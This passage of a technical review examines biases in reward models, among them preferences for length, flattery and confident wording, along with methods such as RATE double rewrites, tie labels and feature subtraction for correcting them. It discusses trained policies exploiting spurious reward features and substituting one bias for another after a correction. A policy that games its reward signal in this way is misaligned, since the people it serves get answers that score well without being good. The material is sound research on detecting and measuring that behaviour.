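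Finally, the model that decides which features matter may itself be biased. The prompt in *BiasReducer* (2026) tells a language model to rate helpfulness and lists features that must not raise the score by themselves, including length, formatting and hedging disclaimers. A judge might count the ibuprofen warning as a hedging disclaimer and rate the two versions as equal, although the prompt also asks for completeness. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that language-model judges also favor flattery, choosing the flattering version in about 75–85% of edited pairs, far more often than people did. If a developer asks such a judge whether added flattery left the quality unchanged, it will often rate the flattering version as better. CROME has the same weakness, because Srivastava and colleagues use a language model both to name the valuable qualities and to verify the rewrites.

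### What a single rewrite measures

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, address unwanted changes by the rewriting model. Their method, the Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator, measures how strongly a trained reward model R responds to an attribute W, which is 1 if a response has the attribute and 0 if it does not. Let Y(1) and Y(0) be two versions of a response that differ only in W. The quantity to estimate is the average treatment effect,

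ATE = E[R(X,Y(1)) − R(X,Y(0))],

where X is the prompt. The same average over only those responses that originally had the attribute is called the ATT, and the average over those that lacked it is the ATU. The two can differ, for instance if making a helpful answer unhelpful costs more than making an unhelpful one helpful gains.

Comparing the average scores of responses with and without the attribute does not measure this effect, because the two groups may differ in other ways. A rewrite gets closer. Write Re(y,w) for the text that a language model produces when told to give response y the value w and change nothing else. The single-rewrite estimate averages

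- R(x,y) − R(x,Re(y,0)) for responses that have the attribute, and
- R(x,Re(y,1)) − R(x,y) for responses that lack it.

Each difference is between an original text, written by a person or a model, and GPT-4o's version of it. GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, whatever it has been told to change, and it can also change the content. When Reber and colleagues asked it to make one reply more positive, the original asked what "task rabbit" meant, but GPT-4o's version explained what the service does. The reward model's score rose from 0.077 to 0.108, but the rise reflects the new content as well as the more positive tone. Even a faithful rewrite has GPT-4o's style, and Fein and colleagues found that reward models' scores depend on how closely a text resembles the writing of particular language models.

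### Rewriting twice

RATE takes the original out of the comparison. The rewriting model changes the attribute and then changes it back, and the estimate uses only the two rewrites:

- R(x,Re(Re(y,0),1)) − R(x,Re(y,0)) for responses that have the attribute, and
- R(x,Re(y,1)) − R(x,Re(Re(y,1),0)) for responses that lack it.

When GPT-4o made the "task rabbit" reply negative again, it remained an explanation and scored 0.094, so the estimated effect of tone for this reply falls from 0.031 to 0.014.

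To prove that the correction works, Reber and colleagues divide the other features of a response into those that rewriting never changes, Z, such as the topic, and those that it may change, ξ, such as spelling. They make two assumptions:

1. The errors do not depend on the direction of the edit. Each rewrite draws new values of ξ from the same distribution, whether it adds the attribute or removes it.
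2. The errors add to the reward. The score is a sum R_WZ(x,W,Z) + R_ξ(x,ξ), so a typo costs the same with or without the attribute.

Both rewrites then have the same expected value of R_ξ, so it cancels in the subtraction, leaving R_WZ(x,1,Z) − R_WZ(x,0,Z). Because the score is a sum, this difference is also the effect of the attribute on the original response, typos included. The estimates of the ATE, ATT and ATU are therefore right on average, and their errors shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of responses. Reber and colleagues present the assumptions as sufficient conditions, which show that imperfect rewrites can give a correct answer in at least some situations.

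### When the errors depend on the direction

Suppose a reward model trained on pool A gives a short answer without typos a score of 0, adds 1.2 if the answer is long, and subtracts 0.8 if it has typos. Both originals in the table contain typos. In the first two rows, the rewriting model always fixes them. In the last two, it fixes them only when it makes an answer longer.

| Typos fixed | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Single-rewrite estimate | RATE |
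|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Long, 0.4 | Short, 0 | Long, 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Always | Short, −0.8 | Long, 1.2 | Short, 0 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Only when lengthening | Long, 0.4 | Short, −0.8 | Long, 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Only when lengthening | Short, −0.8 | Long, 1.2 | Short, 0 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

If the model always fixes typos, RATE is correct for both answers. The errors of the single-rewrite estimate have opposite signs, so they would cancel in a dataset with equal numbers of long and short answers, all with typos. If only the long answers had typos, the single-rewrite average would be 0.8 instead of 1.2.

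The correction fails if the model fixes typos only when rewriting in one direction. For the long original, RATE compares a clean long answer with a short one that still has typos, and counts the typo penalty as an effect of length. Both methods average 1.6 over the two originals, so the second rewrite doesn't help.

A third rewrite would reveal this error, because shortening the long answer again would give a score of 0 instead of −0.8. Some other errors would go undetected no matter how many rewrites were made. If the model adds a worked example whenever it lengthens an answer and removes it whenever it shortens one, the scores will be consistent, and RATE will measure the joint effect of length and examples.

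There is some evidence that it matters whether an edit adds or removes a feature. *RewardExplainer* (2026) had language models rate the quality of rewrites from 1 to 10. With simple rewriting instructions, one judge gave an average of 9.38 for adding a feature and 7.97 for removing one, and a second gave 9.44 and 8.43. A more elaborate procedure that points the rewriting model to the relevant passages narrowed both gaps to about 0.3. These ratings do not directly test the assumption, because a low rating could mean that some of the feature remained rather than that something else changed.

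The additivity assumption can fail too. If length added 1.2 to the reward for a clean answer but only 0.6 for one full of typos, and the rewriting model always fixed typos, RATE would estimate 1.2 for both. That estimate would be correct for the cleaned answers but not for the originals with typos.

### Experiments with RATE

Reber and colleagues first tested RATE on whether a film review starts with a vowel, an attribute that should not matter. They added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it without the initial vowel or the typos, then rewrote that version to restore the vowel, and both rewrites scored −5.6. The single-rewrite estimate is therefore −2.0, and the RATE estimate is 0. Across the dataset, adding more typos made both the single-rewrite estimate and the simple comparison of averages more negative, while the RATE estimate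 stayed near zero.

In a second test, Reber and colleagues replaced the reward model with a classifier that detects positive sentiment, and used length as the attribute. They resampled film reviews so that the share of long reviews rose from 50% to 100% among positive reviews and fell from 50% to 0% among negative ones. The estimate from the simple comparison changed greatly. The estimates from both rewriting methods stayed near zero, although the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards. One rewrite was almost good enough here, since tidier prose should have little effect on a sentiment classifier's score.

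They then measured several leading reward models. Simple comparisons gave much larger effects of length than RATE did, and Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. They print the scores for eight randomly chosen forum answers. With a single rewrite, the longer version scores higher in all eight cases, by 0.019 on average. With RATE's second rewrite, it scores higher in five, and the average difference is 0.002. Many of the originals were carelessly written, and the first rewrite tidied them. Eight answers are too few to estimate the effect of length, but in this sample most of the apparent effect came from comparing an original with a rewrite.

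The method depends on instructions that the rewriting model can follow. GPT-4o sometimes answered a question instead of rephrasing it, so Reber and colleagues added an instruction not to answer. Some attributes also make no sense for some texts. GPT-4o produced the phrase "annoyingly the same size" when asked to change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes and then change it back. Reber and colleagues say that judging whether a rewrite is good enough remains subjective.

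### What RATE leaves to the designer

RATE measures what a trained reward model responds to, not what it should respond to. If a reward model has learned pool A's weight of 1.2 on length, a perfect application of RATE returns 1.2, whatever the intended weight is. Reber and colleagues apply the same procedure to helpfulness, where most designers would want a large effect.

RATE's pairs are not safe to use as ties either, because the errors cancel only on average. If each rewrite gains or loses a useful detail at random, the estimated effect of length is still correct. But one version in each pair has more detail than the other, and a tie label pushes the reward model's weight on detail towards zero, whichever version has more.

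### Length and completeness

When an edit changes a response's length, it can be hard to say what else should stay fixed. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) argues that length affects judgments mainly through the amount of information in a response. With GPT-4 as the judge, detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. But pasting the same answer three times made it longer without adding information, and its win rate fell below 50%. Answers full of broad, unrelated details did much worse than ordinary ones with a similar measured amount of information.

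In the running example, suppose that each unit of length usually brings half a unit of completeness, that completeness is worth 1 per unit and length nothing in itself, and that pool A values completeness as the designer does. The intended weight w is then 0.5 in ordinary responses. Pool A's bias is 0.7. Three comparisons give different results under these assumptions.

| Comparison | Lead according to pool A | Intended lead |
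|---|---|---|
| One unit of padding added | 0.7 | 0 |
| One unit of ordinary extra text added | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Same length, half a unit more complete | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Labelling the second kind of pair as a tie would teach the reward model to ignore completeness. Comparing answers of equal length, as Hu and colleagues do in their benchmark AdapAlpaca, is a good way to assess content, but it cancels out the bias towards length, which only the padded pair isolates.

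Even padding a response may lower its quality, because it wastes the reader's time. People in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues usually preferred the shorter version. The designer has to decide whether brevity is part of quality before labeling any pair a tie.

Fein and colleagues avoid part of this problem by changing a solution's length but not its correctness, which they can check. For school mathematics questions, they generated a correct solution (171 words on average), a wrong one of similar length (184) and a longer version of the correct one (477). They then compared how often a reward model ranked each correct solution above the wrong one. Their stated target is that length should not lead a model to prefer a wrong answer, though it may still affect scores. A designer who values brevity can accept that target, since a mildly lower score for the long solution would rarely put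 it below a wrong one.

All five reward models showed a significant gap between long and short solutions. An older one favoured the long solutions. Several newer ones penalised them, sometimes enough to rank a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length. Fein and colleagues found the average difference between the models' internal representations of long and short correct solutions, then removed that direction before scoring. This narrowed the gaps without reducing accuracy on the short solutions. The test depends on answers that are right or wrong, so it cannot measure how much explanation a grieving user or a beginner needs.

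### Checks of edited pairs

Many developers check edits automatically. *DynaCF* (2026) accepts a shortened response if enough of its words overlap with the original and, in structured domains such as mathematics, if it keeps all the numbers. Those rules protect equations, but a long medical answer could lose its one sentence about blood thinners and still pass. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) keeps a rewrite only if two language models, GPT-5.6 and Opus 5.5, both judge its final answer and substance unchanged. This catches mistakes that either model detects, but not a bias they share.

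Human checks are rarer, and their results vary with the kind of edit. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) tested four kinds of edit that each added a short marker, such as an appeal to authority or popular opinion, and left the body of the answer unchanged. People rated the two versions about equally. Statistical tests of equivalence showed that their average quality ratings changed by less than 0.30 points, while the model judge's scores fell by 0.57 to 1.56 points.

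*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) counts an edit as preserving meaning even when it adds "Warning: This response may be harmful or misleading" to a correct answer and an endorsement to a wrong one. Such additions reversed 33–36% of two leading reward models' correct verdicts on harmlessness and 72–85% on factual questions. But a warning is a claim about the answer, and a reader who does not know the facts could reasonably take it into account. Without a human check that these additions preserve meaning, the rates do not separate unstable judgment from a sensible response to new information.

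*Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026) examined edits to scientific papers more closely. None of its 28 rewrites of whole papers passed checks of their content. The rewrites had changed hedges, qualified claims of novelty differently, or confused what the researchers intended with what they had achieved. In one of the paper's studies, 70.5% of the paragraph edits that could be checked passed. One author then inspected a sample of accepted edits without seeing the checkers' verdicts, and judged all 20 edits to presentation and all 59 edits selected by a search procedure to be valid. With no errors among the 20 presentation edits, their true error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 14%. Because the inspection covered only accepted edits, it also can't show whether the checks rejected valid ones.

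*Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) reports a similar contrast. One author inspected ten examples of each type of edit meant to leave a paper's soundness unchanged, and found that all of them preserved the meaning. Annotators judged 88% of the edits meant to change a paper's reasoning in a specified way to be correct, but they agreed less about whether the resulting text was less sound.

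The best evidence on ordinary chatbot responses comes from the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, which used pairs that had gone through RATE's two rewrites. Few of those pairs ended in a tie, but this doesn't show that people saw clear differences, because agreement was close to chance for length, flattery and jargon. The study's agreement score counts a unanimous vote of the three annotators as 1 and a two-to-one vote as ⅔, so random votes would average 75%. The scores were 72% for length, 74% for flattery, 77% for jargon, 81% for structure and 86% for vagueness. On length, people leaned towards the shorter version overall but agreed no more than chance about particular pairs. Tie labels look most clearly wrong for structure and vagueness, although three of the study's authors supplied the judgments on vagueness.

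Even a modest error rate affects what a reward model learns from ties. Suppose 10% of shortened copies also lose a unit of accuracy, and the reward model keeps its weight of 1.5 on accuracy. A length weight of −0.13 then minimizes the tie loss, because a small reward for brevity offsets the accuracy that the short copies lost. If 30% of the copies lose accuracy, about the share of paragraph edits that failed the checks above, the minimizing weight is −0.43.

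## Checking whether the recovered reward is the intended one

Each of these methods relies on an assumption that the comparisons cannot confirm, such as that one annotator pool is unbiased or that an edit leaves quality unchanged. A developer using such a method will therefore want evidence that the resulting reward model matches the intended reward. Researchers usually report accuracy on comparisons held out of training, or results from tests with a bias they introduced themselves.

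### What the usual tests measure

Held-out comparisons usually come from the same annotators as the training data, so they carry the same bias. Suppose the intended reward is 1.5a, with no weight on length. Pool A judges pairs in which one response is one unit more accurate than the other. The more accurate response is two units longer in half the pairs and two units shorter in the rest. A reward model with pool A's weights, 1.5 on accuracy and 1.2 on length, predicts 85% of the choices. The intended reward predicts only 63%, because pool A usually picks the longer response even when it is less accurate.

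Testing on other annotators changes the result but doesn't show which reward is the intended one. On pool B's choices, the model with pool A's weights scores 62% and the reward 1.5a scores 79%. But if the designer values length at 1.2, the model with pool A's weights is the intended reward, even though it scores lower.

Accuracy also depends only on the order of the scores, while the trained policy also depends on their size. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that doubling every score changes no ranking but has the same effect on the policy as halving β. They cite an experiment with ten reward models trained on increasingly noisy labels. The models' accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the success of policies trained on them, as judged by the other reward models.

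In a planted-bias test, the experimenter knows the right answer because they created the bias, as with the signatures and stock phrases in earlier sections. Such a test can expose a method that fails even when its assumptions hold. But the planted feature is deliberately worthless and usually unrelated to quality, and the experimenter often tells the method which feature to remove. A natural preference for longer responses may be partly justified, length often comes with useful detail, and the developer may not notice the preference. Removing a planted bias therefore shows that the method can remove a known bias, but not that the designer was right to treat a natural preference as a bias.

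### Removing one feature and its possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues study what happens to a policy after a developer removes a single known bias from a reward model. They describe each response by features φ₁ to φ_K, such as its length or how confident it sounds, and fix a test distribution of prompts and responses. The reward model's reliance on the features is the list of coefficients in the best linear fit to its scores:

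g = (E[ΦΦᵀ])⁻¹ E[Φ r],

where Φ is the column of features, r is the score, and the averages run over the test distribution. The basic way to remove feature i is to subtract its fitted contribution:

r′(x,y) = r(x,y) − g_i φ_i(x,y).

On the test distribution, this subtraction sets the reliance on feature i to zero and leaves the other coefficients unchanged. For the reward 1.5a + 1.2s, where s is length, the reliance on length is 1.2, so subtracting 1.2s leaves 1.5a. Real reward models are not linear, so their coefficients, and therefore the correction, depend on which responses are in the test set.

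In this framework, a feature is spurious if the expected true reward does not depend on it, given the prompt and all the other features. The true reward here corresponds to the intended reward r*, so the designer's choice of r* also determines which features are spurious.

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing the best policy before it with the best policy after it, at the same β. They record the change in average true reward and in the average level of every spurious feature other than the targeted one.

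| True reward | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The paper is named after substitution. A policy that can no longer gain reward from one spurious feature may rely more on another, because such features tend to go together. The paper offers some evidence of these links. Eight language models gave 14,375 answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. After adjustment for model and prompt, answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a penalty on length could favour flattery.

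### What a fixed test set cannot show

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed test distribution can distinguish between success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the score uses the true reward of every test response. They prove this by constructing four situations that look identical on the test set but have different outcomes.

Let each response have three features, y₁, y₂ and y₃. The true reward is y₃, the reward model gives y₁ + y₂ + y₃, and the correction removes y₁. In the test set, the features are independent standard normal variables. In the reference model's responses, they are also normal with means of zero and variances of one, but y₁ has a correlation of ρ₂ with y₂ and ρ₃ with y₃. For a linear reward with weights c, the best policy shifts the means by Σc/β, where Σ is the reference model's correlation matrix. Removing y₁ therefore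 changes the average of y₂ by −ρ₂/β and the average true reward by −ρ₃/β, although both correlations are zero in the test set.

| ρ₂ | ρ₃ | Change in y₂ | Change in true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −½ | 0 | +1/(2β) | Success |
| ½ | −½ | −1/(2β) | +1/(2β) | Contaminated success |
| ½ | slightly above 0 | −1/(2β) | slightly below 0 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | ½ | 0 | −1/(2β) | Overcorrection |

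In the two middle rows, y₂ falls from 1.5/β to 1/β, so the policy has less of the second bias. The definition counts any change as redirection, including an improvement. This does not weaken the theorem, because setting ρ₂ to −½ makes y₂ rise instead without changing the test set.

The proof requires the test responses to differ from the reference model's. If they come from the reference model and the developer knows β, the developer can estimate what the policy will do by weighting each response by e^(r/β). Lamparth and colleagues warn that this estimate is unreliable when the policy mostly produces responses that the reference model rarely writes.

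The theorem also concerns the effects of a correction, not whether the corrected reward is the intended one. In all four situations the corrected reward is y₂ + y₃. Anyone who knew the true reward could see on the test set that the two differ, but not how much harm the difference would do.

Conversely, a policy can do worse after a perfect correction. Suppose that the intended reward is 1.5a, that accuracy and length have a correlation of 0.5 in the reference model's responses, and that β = 0.5. A policy trained on pool A's weights reaches an average true reward of 6.3, while one trained on the intended reward reaches only 4.5. By the definitions above, removing the bias was an overcorrection, even though it recovered the intended reward exactly. The policy trained on the biased reward does better because it drifts further from the reference model, and because rewarding length also raises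 accuracy when the two are correlated. After subtracting the penalty for drift, the totals are 0.8 for the biased reward and 2.25 for the intended one. To judge the reward itself, a developer should therefore compare policies that have drifted equally far.

### What would be sufficient

A companion theorem assumes that the developer also measures the features and the true reward on responses from the two optimised policies, and knows which features are spurious. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this information is enough to tell the outcomes apart. The proof is short because these quantities define the outcomes. But the developer must already have the true reward and the list of spurious features, so the theorem can't be used to find them.

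Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the corrected reward model for training or for selecting responses, starting from at least two different reference models. They also recommend tracking at least length, confidence and flattery, and reporting how much the correction changed the spread of the scores. If true reward falls, the developer can try subtracting different fractions of g_i φ_i. An improvement at some fraction suggests that the full correction was too strong. If no fraction helps, they suggest that the feature had real value. The pool A example is an exception, because length is worthless there but every fraction still lowers the true reward at fixed β. They acknowledge a similar exception in their linear model.

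### An experiment with a length penalty

To look for substitution in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback prompts, using a leading open reward model to score responses. They subtracted λ points from each score for every 100 tokens in the response, and trained four policies at each of three values of λ.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
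|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open questions) | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

The penalty shortened the responses as intended, but the policies became less accurate on open questions and slightly more confident. Training without the penalty caused neither change. At λ = 8, the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy was wide, from 0.29 to 0.52, but lay below the interval for λ = 0. Flattery, measured by how often a policy abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, showed no clear trend.

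The paper classifies this as harmful substitution, with factual accuracy as the true reward and stated confidence as the second spurious feature. It proposes that a length penalty discourages hedging, and that reward models already favour answers that sound confident. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test whether the reward model drove the rise in confidence. Confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, so most of the harm may have come from an excessive penalty. The experimenters set λ by hand instead of estimating the reward model's reliance on length. They also used only one reward model, one policy model and one set of prompts, and did not check whether the penalised policies refused to answer more often.

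### Published corrections under selection

Lamparth and colleagues then re-tested two published corrections for length on five reward models. The first, a calibration method by Huang and colleagues, fits a smooth curve of score against length and subtracts it. The second, the method of Fein and colleagues described earlier, removes a direction from the reward model's internal representation. For each prompt, a small language model wrote 64 responses and the reward model selected the one it scored highest.

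On AlpacaEval, a set of general prompts, the calibration reduced the average absolute correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when all prompts were pooled. But pooling mixes in differences between prompts, which don't affect which response wins because selection compares only responses to the same prompt. Among responses to the same prompt, the average rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. On school mathematics questions, it rose from 0.076 to 0.096.

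The effects on quality were small and mixed. Responses selected after calibration won significantly less than half of the comparisons against those selected by the uncorrected reward models for two models, and significantly more than half for two others, in each case by at most 2 percentage points. On the mathematics questions, one model's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. The method of Fein and colleagues reduced the within-prompt correlation for all five models on AlpacaEval and improved the win rate for four; the fifth model's win rate was 46.2%. Some researchers worked on both that method and the re-test, which did not tune the calibration to each model.

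They also surveyed 30 works on correcting biases. In five, including the two from the re-test, the policy got worse in at least one setting. Twelve reported an improvement but did not track enough other spurious features to rule out substitution. These include the independence penalty of Wang and colleagues, the off-topic ties of RRM, the length-matched pairs of Kim and colleagues, and CROME. CROME's developers did track refusals of harmless requests, which were 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points more frequent than with an uncorrected reward model. The remaining thirteen works did not isolate the correction's effect on a policy. The survey shows that the evidence is incomplete, not that the methods failed.

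### What carries over to methods based on invariance

The outcomes depend only on the policies before and after a correction, so a developer can classify any method by its outcome, including BA-DPO and training on ties. A test set that differs from the policy's own responses is a problem for these methods too. Lamparth and colleagues add that removing several features at once does not solve this problem, and that even a good result on the policy's responses rules out substitution only among the features the developer measured.

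The formal results about subtraction have a narrower scope. The reliance g is a regression coefficient, so it measures association rather than counterfactual invariance. A reward that depended only on what the designer values would have no second bias for a policy to exploit. The methods in earlier sections are designed to recover such a reward, but are guaranteed to do so only under their assumptions. If the designer declares one attribute and annotators have two biases, a policy can still exploit the second, as it could when Ferrara and colleagues declared only one of two planted biases.

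Retraining can also change the weight on accuracy, which subtraction doesn't. Subtracting 1.2s from pool A's reward leaves that weight at 1.5, but training with ties raised it to 2.1 in the earlier example. A developer could detect this increase in the reward model itself.

None of these checks identifies w, so it has to be determined from other information. If length is actually worth 0.4 but the designer has declared it worthless, a developer who adopts that declaration will measure the policy's success against the wrong reward.

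### Verified correct answers

When a question has a known answer, evaluators can count the correct response as the better one, regardless of what annotators prefer. Fein and colleagues used such questions to measure several biases besides length. Reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with an expression of doubt. Accuracy also depended on whether the correct option came first or last in a list.

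The test for flattery used only questions that a reward model answered correctly when the user made no suggestion. When the user proposed a wrong answer, the five models agreed in 24% to 63% of cases. When the user proposed the correct answer, they agreed in 60% to over 99% of cases, although they should have agreed in all of them. The correction that narrowed the length gaps also reduced the bias about doubt. It did not work for flattery, because it could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without side effects such as reducing agreement with correct ones.

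Questions with known answers can also show whether a feature carries useful information. Fein and colleagues appended "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers and checked whether the reward model preferred high confidence for answers it could identify correctly. Removing the confidence directions raised the correlation with correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. The removal discarded mostly bias in the first model and useful information in the second.

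In the running example, verified answers could narrow the range for w. Suppose that a correct answer is one unit more accurate than a wrong one, and that the designer requires it to win even when the wrong answer is two units longer. Then 1.5 − 2w must be positive, so w is below 0.75. Pool A's total weight on length is 1.2, so more than 0.45 of it is bias. Comparing pools could not show this. But w could still be 0 or 0.4, since an answer key can't be used to rank two correct answers of different lengths.

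Annotators' preference for length does not affect an answer key, but checking responses against the key can reintroduce bias. Developers often use a language model to recognise the correct answer in free text, as Lamparth and colleagues did for TriviaQA. If that model treats confident wording as a sign of correctness, its bias would carry over into the results. The larger difficulty is that answer keys do not cover domains such as personal advice. A designer who applies a limit on w from mathematics to personal advice assumes that length has the same value in both, which the example of summaries and stories called into question.

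### Annotators' stated reasons

Another possible source is the annotator's own explanation. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReCouPLe, a method that trains a reward model on comparisons with a short reason attached. People compare trajectories, which are records of what a simulated robot observed and did. In the paper's opening example, an annotator always prefers that the robot pick up a large red box over a small blue one. The reward model can predict every choice from colour alone, but then it fails when the large box is blue. The reason "because the box is larger" shows that the preference is based on size.

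ReCouPLe uses a fixed language model to turn the task description into a vector θ and the reason into a vector ψ. A trainable network turns each trajectory τ into a vector φ(τ), and the reward is the inner product φ(τ) · θ. The method splits φ(τ) into a part parallel to ψ and a part at right angles to it:

φ∥ = (φ · ψ / |ψ|²) ψ and φ⊥ = φ − φ∥.

The reward is then the sum of r∥ = φ∥ · θ, which the reason explains, and a remainder r⊥ = φ⊥ · θ. Training combines three terms:

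- The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, applied to r∥ alone, so that the stated reason must account for the choice.
- A constraint on the remainder. The strict version penalises any difference in r⊥ between the two trajectories. The looser version only encourages the difference in r∥ to be larger, and adds the ordinary loss on the whole reward.
- A limit on the share of the reward that r∥ can take up, so that the remainder does not vanish.

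The strict constraint treats the two trajectories as tied in every respect except the one the annotator gave as a reason. This resembles a tie on an edited pair, except that the annotator's reason takes the place of the edit.

In the main test, a robot had to pick up, push, place or pull the larger of two cubes. The larger cube was always red in two tasks and always blue in the other two, and the experimenters swapped the colours for testing. The table shows the percentage of test pairs that each reward model ordered correctly, averaged over the tasks in each setting. Some models received the state of the scene as numbers and others received images.

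| Reward model | Numbers, 2 tasks | Numbers, 4 tasks | Images, 2 tasks | Images, 4 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 71.0 | 86.4 | 42.0 | 70.5 |
| Reasons added through a simpler extra loss | 71.0 | 85.0 | 55.2 | 88.9 |
| ReCouPLe, strict | 88.0 | 87.8 | 84.7 | 98.5 |
| ReCouPLe, looser | 72.0 | 81.9 | 68.0 | 98.5 |

The strict version scored highest or tied for highest in every column, but with numerical inputs and four tasks it beat the model without reasons by only 1.4 points. Reasons helped much more with images, where colour is easy to pick up. The looser version beat the strict one in a test where preferred trajectories had a different background colour and the reasons varied. After the experimenters swapped the backgrounds, the looser version ordered 79.3% and 90.0% of pairs correctly on two tasks, compared with 71.3% and 76.0% for the strict version and 36.7% and 22.7%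 for a model without reasons.

Reasons also helped on a task absent from training, where the strict version raised accuracy from 54.7% to 66.3%. Not every comparison needs a reason, since accuracy on picking up the larger cube was 78.3% when only a quarter of the comparisons had one, close to the 82.0% when all of them did.

These reasons were simulated, not collected from people. In the cube tasks, the reason given was always the true one. In the other tasks, a program sampled a reason from the components of the true reward, more often choosing those that contributed most to the preferred trajectory's lead. The simulated annotators were unbiased, so the experiments address a lack of overlap rather than annotator bias. Hwang and colleagues note that real reasons may be noisy or expensive to collect.

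Reasons given by real annotators could share the annotators' bias. Suppose a member of pool A picks a response that is longer but less accurate. If they call it "more thorough", ReCouPLe will attribute the preference to whatever φ associates with thoroughness, which may be length. If they mistakenly call it more accurate, the method will train the accuracy part of the reward to favour the less accurate response. Noise in the reasons might average out over many annotators, but a shared habit of describing long answers as better informed would not.

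If an annotator accurately explains a choice by saying "because it is longer", the developer learns that length influenced the choice, which helps estimate the total weight of 1.2. The developer must still decide whether length ought to count, because the annotator hasn't said. To find out, the developer would have to ask a different question, such as whether the annotator would still endorse the choice after learning that length had decided it. The answer could depend on how that question is worded.
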